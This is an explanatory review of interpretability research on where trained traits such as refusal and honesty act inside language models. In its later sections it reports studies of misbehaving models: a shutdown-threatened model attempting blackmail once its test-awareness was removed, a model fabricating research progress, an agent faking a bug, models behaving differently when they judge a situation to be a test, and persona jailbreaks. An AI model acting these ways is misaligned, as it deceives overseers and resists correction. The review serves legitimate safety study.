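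Patching only a late component can easily make a computation that began earlier look as if it happens late. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". If researchers take only the neuron's output from a run on "Nobel Peace" and insert it into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" again. They might conclude that the neuron produces the completion alone, but the inserted output already depends on the attention head's copying.

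The same thing happens with the toy models. If a researcher replaces everything in the residual stream just before the last layer, including the plan and the harm signal, with values from a harmless run, both models comply. This doesn't establish that the filtering happens late, because Model B's last layer only passes the plan on. The residual stream carries early results forward, so a late intervention can succeed by changing a signal that the network computed much earlier. A successful patch at some layer shows only that the relevant information is present by that layer.

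One remedy is to patch each layer in turn and find the earliest one where the patch works. Another is to patch as little as possible, for example the plan but not the harm signal. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, which changes the input that one component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. A researcher could use it to test whether the harm signal affects the last layer directly or only through the plan.

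Some attention heads do little until researchers disable another head, and then take over much of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. So if a model still refuses after researchers ablate a part, that part may normally contribute a good deal to refusal.

A third toy model, with Model B's plan and Model A's last layer, shows how a single experiment could mislead a researcher studying a trait. On a harmful request, its plan is −3 and the last layer subtracts 5, for a score of −8. If the researcher removes the last layer, the model still refuses at −3, as Model B does. If they keep the last layer and patch in the plan from a harmless run, the model scores 2 − 5 = −3 and refuses, as Model A does. Each experiment suggests a different design, and the model complies only when the researcher does both.

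Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough, and recommend patching in the sufficient direction. In the third toy model, that means starting from a harmless request. Inserting either the harmful run's plan or its harm signal at the last layer gives −3, so the experiment reveals both parts. If a trait needs two parts together, the necessary direction works better, because disrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

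*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way the original prompt is disrupted could change a patching experiment's conclusions, so a single patching result is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores a behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect holds on examples not used to find it.

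### Comparing a model with its base

In the toy models, we know the plan would be 2 without the trait. For a real model, researchers can run the same requests through the base and post-trained models and compare the activations layer by layer. If both models favor the same reply until the last few layers, that suggests a filter, whereas differences in the middle layers that affect the reply suggest shaping.

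A difference shows that post-training changed something at that point, though not necessarily the trait. The change may also be smaller than it seems. Barez and colleagues point out that the direction for a feature can rotate during further training. A tool that compares features may then list the rotated feature as new. Even if the tool finds a feature for confessing past faults only in the post-trained model, that model may not use it, and the base model may have represented the same thing in another way. Steering or ablating the feature would be a better test of whether it matters.

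Other researchers study weights instead of activations. They copy some of a safety-trained model's weights into a matching model without that training and check whether refusals transfer (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*). This shows which weights are enough to transfer the behaviour, but not where in a forward pass refusal is determined.

For example, suppose a base model already has Model A's last layer but no working harm signal, so $H$ is always 0 and it complies with every request. Post-training then changes only the early layers, so that they compute $H$. All the changed weights are in the early layers, and copying them into the base model transfers the refusals. But the trained model is still an output filter, because its plan remains 2 on every request.

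Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in a real language model, GPT-J. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they studied 652 facts that the model had learned. For each fact, they disrupted the model's input with random noise, restored activations a few layers at a time, and recorded where the right answer recovered. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The measurements did not predict which edits worked, so the layer where restoring activations had the largest effect was not reliably the best place to edit the fact.

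The measurements of where a fact was stored hardly helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the measurements raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits at layer 6 worked almost perfectly on average, although many facts seemed to be stored in other layers. A trait may not behave like a fact, but removing refusals by editing a layer does not by itself show that refusal originates there.

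### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

To find out whether a trait acts before the answer, researchers need to read something like the model's plan while it is still working. They can use the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They can also train a probe to predict what the model will go on to do. Many steering directions instead come from finished answers, in which the behaviour has already happened.

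Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained in these two ways in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They used four open models, with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and following instructions that someone has planted in the text. When they gave a model the same prompt ten times, 23 to 88 per cent of prompts produced the behaviour in some runs but not others, depending on the model and the behaviour.

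They then estimated how likely the behaviour was at each point in a response. They cut the response off after each sentence, had the model finish it at least ten times, and counted how often the behaviour occurred. In one example, the model had a 70 per cent chance of going on to comply with a harmful request when its response opened with "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40 per cent when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

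For each behaviour, Kortukov and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the middle-layer activations at the end of each sentence. They trained it on responses to 100 prompts and tested it on responses to 100 others. The probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64 to 91 per cent of cases, with the highest accuracy for refusal. Accuracy exceeded 70 per cent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

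A second set of probes, trained in the same way but only on activations from the final answers, learned to detect a behaviour that was already in the text. They were significantly worse than the first set at predicting what a model would do from its earlier reasoning. The gap shrank in the last third of the reasoning, and the two sets did about equally well on the final answers.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent a behaviour in finished text differently from one that is still to come. Their evidence supports distinguishing the two in experiments, but it is weaker on how the representations differ. A probe trained on reasoning may do badly on answers, or the reverse, just because they are different kinds of text. A probe could also predict refusals fairly well by recognising the kinds of request that a model usually refuses, without detecting anything like a plan.

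They also used their predictions to control what the models wrote. At each step a model wrote ten candidate sentences, and a probe picked the one that seemed least likely to lead to the behaviour (or most likely, if they wanted more of it). In the smallest model this cut how often it sided with a user who was wrong from 69.7 to 13.8 per cent, though 8 per cent of its responses no longer followed the required format. Because the method selects text without changing the activations, its success shows that the predictions are useful but doesn't show that the features behind them cause the behaviour.

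Any measurement of when a trait becomes active has to account for this. Suppose a study builds a refusal direction from finished refusals and finds that it becomes active only once the model starts its answer. The direction may only indicate that the text so far is a refusal. It would then appear late even if the model's processing of the request had already determined that it would refuse.

### Signatures of each design

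The table shows what each design should look like in a real model, along with a result that could mislead. A trait that does some of both, as in the third toy model, would give a mixture of results.

| Signature | Upstream shaping | Output filtering | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in depth | The developing reply differs from the base model's by the early or middle layers | The developing reply matches the base model's until a late layer | Late layers also carry what earlier layers computed |
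| Timing in the text | The difference appears while the model reads the request or early in its reasoning | The reasoning heads towards the unwanted answer, and the reply turns away from it | A direction built from finished answers may appear late in either design |
| Reach into other judgements | Other tasks that depend on the same reading of the situation change too | Only the kinds of reply that training targeted change | Developers can train a filter on many kinds of task |
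| Surviving contrary inclination | Little or none, and disabling late steps does not release it | The unwanted answer is still forming, and disabling the filter releases it | A model can represent an answer without leaning towards it |
| Removing the early representation | The plan changes, and the reply changes with it | The plan stays the same, and only the reply changes | The reply changes in both designs, so the reply alone cannot decide |

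## What a trained assistant registers while reading the user's message

If a trait shapes a model's processing from early on, the activations should show some sign of it while the model is still reading the user's message. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for such signs by comparing what a post-trained Claude model and its base model represent at the same point in the same message. In other experiments, they removed representations from a model and recorded how its behaviour changed.

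Researchers developed the Jacobian lens to get a readable list of words from any activation. A probe would have required them to decide in advance which concept to look for.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at one position in a middle layer and lets the rest of the forward pass run. The final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones then change slightly too. For small changes the relationship is nearly linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in one number of the middle-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

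$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the steps that the network normally applies after its last layer:

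$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce.

Averaging separates an activation's general tendency from its effect in one text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". Strengthening the spider direction in this prompt would raise the score of "8". In most other texts it would not, but it would still make the model more likely to mention a spider. An average over a thousand texts therefore keeps the link to "spider" and loses most of the link to "8". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the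 average itself, which favours directions whose effects hold across contexts and persist from token to token.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobians are largest between a position and itself, and at a few particular positions. The lens therefore mostly measures what an activation makes the model likely to say soon. Because the texts were only 128 tokens long, it cannot have measured any effect on a reply several hundred tokens away.

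Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether models use what the lens finds. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, the same kind of swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A word in the readout may play no part in the model's current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So if the lens lists "dangerous", the model has that information in a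 form it could put into words, but its reply may not depend on it.

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that a single token can name. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. An attitude such as reluctance to help with one part of a request might not show up clearly, even if the model represents it.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the lens produces mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, a band they call the workspace, it lists abstract concepts that often persist across neighbouring words. In the last few layers, it shows the next token instead. In one experiment, they told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange"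 in the workspace layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, because its linear approximation has to span most of the network there. The researchers also ran an experiment that does not rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. The network seems to settle on an interpretation at about the depth where the lens becomes readable. A trait could still influence the earlier layers in ways the lens does not detect.

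The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and share a small amount of information through a common channel. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they at first objected that nobody had shown all-or-none entry into the workspace, which they regard as a reliable sign of conscious access in brains. After Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with blended countries, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledged a quick transition to one interpretation. They still think it unclear whether the limits of the model's workspace resemble those in people, and they note that it largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's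 workspace.

These differences matter more for comparisons with consciousness than for locating a trait. Locating a trait requires only a middle stage whose contents differ from both the input and the next token, and the evidence for one is fairly good. Some of it comes from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, the reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind and expects the lens to be useful but limited. The informal project *JLence* rebuilt the lens from its published description and ran it on four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Hugging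 Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Another experiment suggests that even withholding a word depends on the early part of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked for a different one. The pattern held across 63 such items, and removing the direction for a different country, or for another item of the same kind, had a much smaller effect. A model may therefore need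 an early representation of an answer to hold that answer back, just as the filter in toy Model A needs the harm signal.

The lens misses much of a model's processing, since the word directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these directions at every position, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but at the heaviest setting its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that require several steps of unwritten reasoning. They call the surviving abilities automatic and warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic too if training reinforced it enough. The same could be true of refusals trained on thousands of similar requests. If the lens shows no reaction to a harmful request, that is therefore only weak evidence that the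 model reacts late.

### Reactions on the user's own words

In the clearest comparison between a base model and its post-trained version, a user reports having taken the painkiller Tylenol. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version of the message, which is standard, and 8,000 mg in the other, a dangerous overdose. The user does not seem worried and adds that "all my pain is gone". Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens in layer 58 at the word "is", which comes well before the user asks for anything.

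In the post-trained model, the readout included "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models still wrote similar replies.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models differ because a base model has to predict how the user's message will continue, and someone who is pleased to be free of pain is unlikely to write "WARNING" next. A post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's words, so training can use the activations at those positions for something else, such as preparing the assistant's response. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it directly.

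The researchers looked for the same pattern in three small sets of prompts. In nine of the prompts, the user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The researchers tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". At each token they took the median rank of these words across the workspace layers, then recorded the best rank anywhere in the user's message and the best rank in the reply. The words were at the top of the readout during the reply in both the base and post-trained models, but during the user's message they came at or near the top much more often in the post-trained model.

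Ten other prompts described a hazard the user had not recognised, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, and the researchers tracked words such as "toxic" and "danger". Seven more asked the model to think of an item in some category without revealing it yet. For these, the researchers tracked the item the model later named, which often appeared in the post-trained model's readout while the model was still reading the instruction. Both sets showed the same pattern as the bereavement prompts.

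The three sets contain 26 prompts in total, and the researchers wrote each one to provoke a reaction they had specified beforehand. Some of the tracked words could describe the topic of the message as well as the assistant's response to it, as "grief" could for a message about a death. However, the base model processed the same messages, so the topic alone does not explain why the words ranked higher after post-training. The bigger weakness is that a single laboratory made the comparison on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues have published their prompts, and several developers of open models release both base and post-trained versions, so other researchers could repeat the comparison fairly easily.

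These reactions meet the definition of upstream shaping because they occur while the model is processing the user's message. Attention cannot access later tokens, so the activations at "is" cannot depend on anything in the reply, and whatever the lens detects there cannot result from the model checking a draft and rejecting it. Both models received identical text, so post-training must have changed what the network represents at that word. Once layer 58 contains a safety assessment, attention heads in every higher layer can use it at every later position, and those layers include more than half of the workspace.

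The reply may not depend on the assessment, which might only feed a late filter, as in toy Model A. The base model's similar replies show that a network can produce such a reply without first reacting to the user's words. To find out whether the post-trained model relies on its early reaction, someone would have to remove "unsafe" and "dangerous" at those positions and see whether the reply changed. Gurnee and colleagues did not report doing this for the Tylenol prompts.

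A concept present while a model reads the user's message can affect its reply much later. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. In most trials the model named the word at the right point in its answer, and the intervention did not make it say the word earlier. The researchers then disabled the one per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers that seemed best suited to carrying such content between positions. The rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of random heads caused no drop. A safety assessment made while reading the message could therefore reach the reply by the same route, although the experiment used concepts that the researchers had planted.

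The roleplay results come from a slightly later position, the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Gurnee and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, they identified the model as Claude in its instructions. In the second, they instructed it to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet. In the third, they used 12 long conversations in which the assistant's replies gradually drifted away from Claude's usual character. Another model had written these replies, but the researchers presented them as Sonnet 4.5's own.

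In the roleplay and drift settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked high before the model began its reply. Neither word did so in the default setting, or in the base model on the same conversations. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the text, so its high rank is unlikely to be a simple echo of the text. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign that the post-trained model represents the coming reply as different from what it would normally say.

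If that is right, post-training leads the model to represent something about its reply before writing it. But the model might still play the demon exactly as it would have without that representation. The researchers found other reactions with no visible effect, including the word "BUT" after they made the model choose an option it had previously rejected. A reaction can therefore occur early enough to shape a reply and still have little influence on it.

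### Reading a situation as a test

In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the program running the audit returned fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. At one position in those results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised that the results were false, but its reply ignored them and made up research progress instead. Nobody tested what the model would have written with that recognition removed.

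Gurnee and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on a scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant at a company and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

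The researchers collected 28 tokens that indicated the scenario was artificial, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without removing the corresponding directions from the workspace layers at every position.

The intact model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of runs it stated in its written reasoning that the situation was a test. With the directions removed, it stated this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the large majority of these altered runs, giving ethical reasons, for example that blackmail would be wrong whatever its own situation.

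In those 13 runs, the emails and the temptation were the same, but the model treated the shutdown as real. This fits Zare's point about systems that differ only in their estimate of the context. It is also the clearest evidence so far that a model's behavior can depend on how it interprets a situation.

Good conduct of this kind can be fragile. Some of Sonnet 4.5's restraint depended on an interpretation that would be absent or mistaken in a real company. Someone who doesn't steal because she has noticed a security camera is also responding to what she sees, but that doesn't make her honest. The remaining refusals did not depend on those 28 directions and may have come from an early representation of blackmail as wrong, a late filter, or both. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

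The drop in stated awareness doesn't by itself show that the model was less aware. The directions in the lens are defined as the ones that make a model say particular words, so removing those for "fake" and "scenario" while the model writes its reasoning will make those words less likely, whatever it has inferred about the situation. The missing sentences could also have affected the decision, because the model reads its own reasoning as it writes. Removing the directions only while the model read the emails, and not while it wrote its reasoning, would have separated the effect of what it inferred from the effect of what it wrote.

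A second method partly supports the interpretation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responds to invented or suspicious material, including hoax science articles and the blackmail emails. When they suppressed it, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. This again measures what the model wrote, but the researchers found the feature differently.

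The same kind of reading appears in other evaluations. Gurnee and colleagues scored each Claude Opus 4.6 transcript by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" relative to a hundred unrelated words. Of 16 sets of evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and 10 scored higher than real conversations. Evaluations of sycophancy and blackmail were among the highest. Rewriting the prompts to resemble real use lowered the scores in all 11 sets they tried, and clearly in eight. The measure is crude, since "fictional" would also rank high in a conversation about novels. Still, the results suggest that researchers who test a trait often observe it in a model that represents its situation as artificial.

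### Training a reflection that nobody asks for

If a model uses representations of what it might say when it decides what to do, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers started with ten thousand task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. They had Haiku 4.5 work on each task and cut off its work at a randomly chosen turn. In some of the transcripts, the model had already done something undesirable, such as rewriting a function to suppress a test failure. In others, it could have done something undesirable but had not. The rest were selected at random.

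Where they cut the transcript, they added a short question asking the model to pause and reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do next. To get a good answer, they showed Haiku 4.5 twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task in natural language. They then deleted the principles, leaving only the transcript, the question and the reflection.

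Finally, they trained Haiku 4.5 on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, calculating the training error only on the reflection. The model learned to produce such reflections when asked, but the training never rewarded or corrected the actions in the transcripts.

They evaluated the trained model without asking it to reflect. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and edited the code to create one. The model then had to write a brief progress summary. The second test used 100 short scenarios. In each, the instructions gave the model a professional role and hid a deceptive order in the description, such as overstating a client's legal risk to increase the fees. A user then asked an innocent question. In both tests, they sampled five responses per case, and a language model scored each from 0 (openly disclosing the problem) to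 1 (full dishonesty).

After training, the words whose lens activation had risen most included "ethical", "honestly", "truth" and "transparent". These activations were measured on the prompts, before the model had written any of its response. To test whether they affected honesty, the researchers removed the directions for such words from the workspace layers of both the original and the trained model. They removed 176 directions in the fabrication test and 63 in the deception test. The table gives the average dishonesty scores.

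| Test | Original Haiku 4.5 | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabrication, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deception, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The results on the fabrication test are good evidence that the trait shapes processing from early on. Training scored only the reflections, so it did not directly reward a filter on progress summaries. The summaries still became more honest, and ethical concepts appeared in the activations before the summary began. When the researchers removed those concepts, most of the gain disappeared. This is evidence that behaviour depends on the early representation, which the Tylenol comparison did not provide.

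Part of the reversal may have occurred simply because removing the directions for words such as "honestly" or "truth" makes those words harder to write. Most of the improvement came from summaries that openly admitted the fabrication, whereas the original model's summaries had only made it clear to a careful reader, and an open admission may well use such words. Removing the same directions from the original model did not change its score, but it made fewer open admissions to begin with. As with the blackmail scenario, removing the directions only while the model reads the prompt would be a cleaner test.

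The comparison was also between the trained model and an untrained one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on reflections rather than on any text with similar ethical content. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not yet know how widely the method works, or whether it can instil anything more specific than a tendency to consider ethical principles.

Removing the directions made the original model more dishonest on the deception test too, so the fair comparison is between the two models with the directions removed. Training had created a gap of 0.33 between the models, and the removal reduced it to 0.25. About three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on something other than those 63 words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it came from other concepts in the workspace, or from changes in those layers that the lens does not capture.

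## Persona and emotion representations in the middle layers

The Jacobian lens shows only concepts that a single token can name. A character, such as a patient adviser or a spiteful one, may have no such token, so researchers look for characters by averaging and subtracting activations. They have found directions for individual traits, the usual persona of a chat assistant, and emotions. Steering a model along these directions can change its behavior a great deal. It is harder to establish whether steering changes how the model interprets a situation or only how it writes.

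### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to find a direction for any trait that someone can describe in words. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model reads the trait's description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The language model also writes forty questions that should bring the trait out. The model under study answers twenty of them under both kinds of prompt. Researchers average its residual stream over each response, and the persona vector is the difference-of-means direction between responses with the trait and responses without it. They keep the vector from the layer where steering works best and test it on the other twenty questions. Lambert notes that developers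 can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or to suppress it if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

Feng and colleagues built vectors for ten traits, and a second model scored the steered responses from 0 to 100. Adding the "careless" vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. Adding the "self-interested" vector raised the self-interest score only from 7.7 to 12.6, and doubling the vector's strength raised it to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. If so, later layers might be counteracting the vector, which would be a form of output filtering. But the vector may instead represent self-interest poorly, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

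The procedure also records activations while the model is writing replies that already show the trait. Kortukov and colleagues found that directions extracted from finished answers can be poor predictors of what a model is going to do. A persona vector for evil might therefore capture how evil replies sound rather than what leads a model to write them.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses in which the model had not taken on the role, averaged the middle-layer activations of the rest, and looked for the directions along which the roles varied most. Evaluators and consultants were at one end of the main direction, and bards and ghosts were at the other.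 The models' default assistant persona was almost at the consultants' end of this direction but nearer the middle of the next nine.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles that the models had fully adopted. One test assigned the models job titles. Qwen normally answered as a language model even when its prompt called it an economist. Steering its activations away from the assistant end of the axis made it claim to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

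The axis also affects harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These produced harmful responses 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kind of question alone. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate, mostly without causing refusals. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against polluting businesses, but when steered it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. A step that only blocked bad answers would have produced a refusal here, so steering seems to have changed the content the model was developing.

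Models can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, and drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, and less on its previous position. The model would then recompute the assistant persona at each turn, which could explain why the persona is so easy to dislodge.

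To test whether drift predicts bad behaviour, the researchers started 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The model complied more often when its first response lay further from the assistant end. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. The role itself also matters, since demons give more harmful answers than angels even though both are about equally far from the assistant. The role prompt stays in the text throughout, so it could cause both the shift in position and the compliance.

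Better evidence that the position itself matters comes from a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a minimum position along it. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula raises an activation from 3 to 5 and leaves one at 6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, Lu and colleagues capped activations at every token, so the capping may have changed how the models read the prompt, how they wrote the reply, or both.

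### A harmful character learned from bad advice

Fine-tuning can also shift a model to a different character unintentionally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one narrow topic also becomes malicious on unrelated topics. This spread suggests that the training did more than teach the model a habit for that one topic.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, compares GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about two million features, trained on a middle layer of the base model. The same group had previously found that this training strengthened several features related to misaligned personas. This time they examined the 1,000 features it weakened most. Many of the important ones were related to answering questions,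 explaining things and giving advice.

OpenAI then steered the models with one feature at a time. Restoring the feature that had weakened the most brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and the text stayed coherent. In the original model, adding a misaligned-persona feature caused misalignment, but suppressing a helpful-assistant feature often had only a limited effect. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned features as driving the bad behaviour and the helpful ones as protecting against it.

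This difference bears on whether the original model had a malicious inclination that its helpful features were holding back. If it did, suppressing those features should have revealed it, but it mostly didn't. However, the researchers found at least ten protective features and suppressed them one at a time, so the others could have compensated, as in the third toy model, where the model still refuses if only one of the two safeguards is removed.

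The feature that had weakened the most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message, before the first word of the reply. It also looks a lot like a feature for writing style, since it responds to instructional text, and strengthening it produces clear, practical advice while weakening it produces whimsical, abstract answers. Perhaps the model does not represent the assistant's tone separately from its values, or perhaps text written as sensible instructions is just unlikely to be malicious.

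### Style or judgement

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, concluded that persona directions mostly concern style. They built persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block in two small models. Each persona's direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer, and then stayed nearly constant to the end of the network. When they steered the output of each block separately, only that attention layer had a large effect, except that for made-up facts in Qwen the effective layer was one lower.

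The table gives these layers and the ones where capping worked best, as a share of each model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Share of depth | What researchers found there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | Persona direction turns, then stays constant | Izawa and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% | Persona direction turns, then stays constant | Izawa and colleagues |
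| Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 72–83% | Capping works best | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 70–89% | Capping works best | Lu and colleagues |

The layers vary considerably between models, but all come before the last tenth of the network. Intervening at these layers is effective, but Hase and colleagues' work on facts showed that the layers where intervention works need not be where a model stores or computes something. Izawa and colleagues took their measurements on response tokens, so their result concerns the depth at which a persona affects the words a model is writing. The persona could have been set much earlier in the text.

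Within the attention layer, three heads accounted for most of the effect. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads, because steering them changes the style of a response but has little effect on its factual accuracy or on how well the model follows instructions. Their evidence that only style changes is weaker than the name suggests. Traits such as evil and sycophancy affect what a response recommends as well as how it sounds. When they steered the whole residual stream in other experiments, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by no more than half a per cent for most traits, even when the model's text had become incoherent. Stable scores on such a test are therefore poor evidence that a model's judgement is intact.

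Research on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes three kinds of experiment that could separate style from judgement. In one, the model answers with a single letter, so tone cannot affect the result and a different letter means a different choice. In another, researchers steer only the words that describe an option and leave the reply alone, so the effect has to pass through what the model reads. In the third, steering changes a decision while the text around it sounds the same, which makes style an unlikely explanation.

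### Emotion vectors

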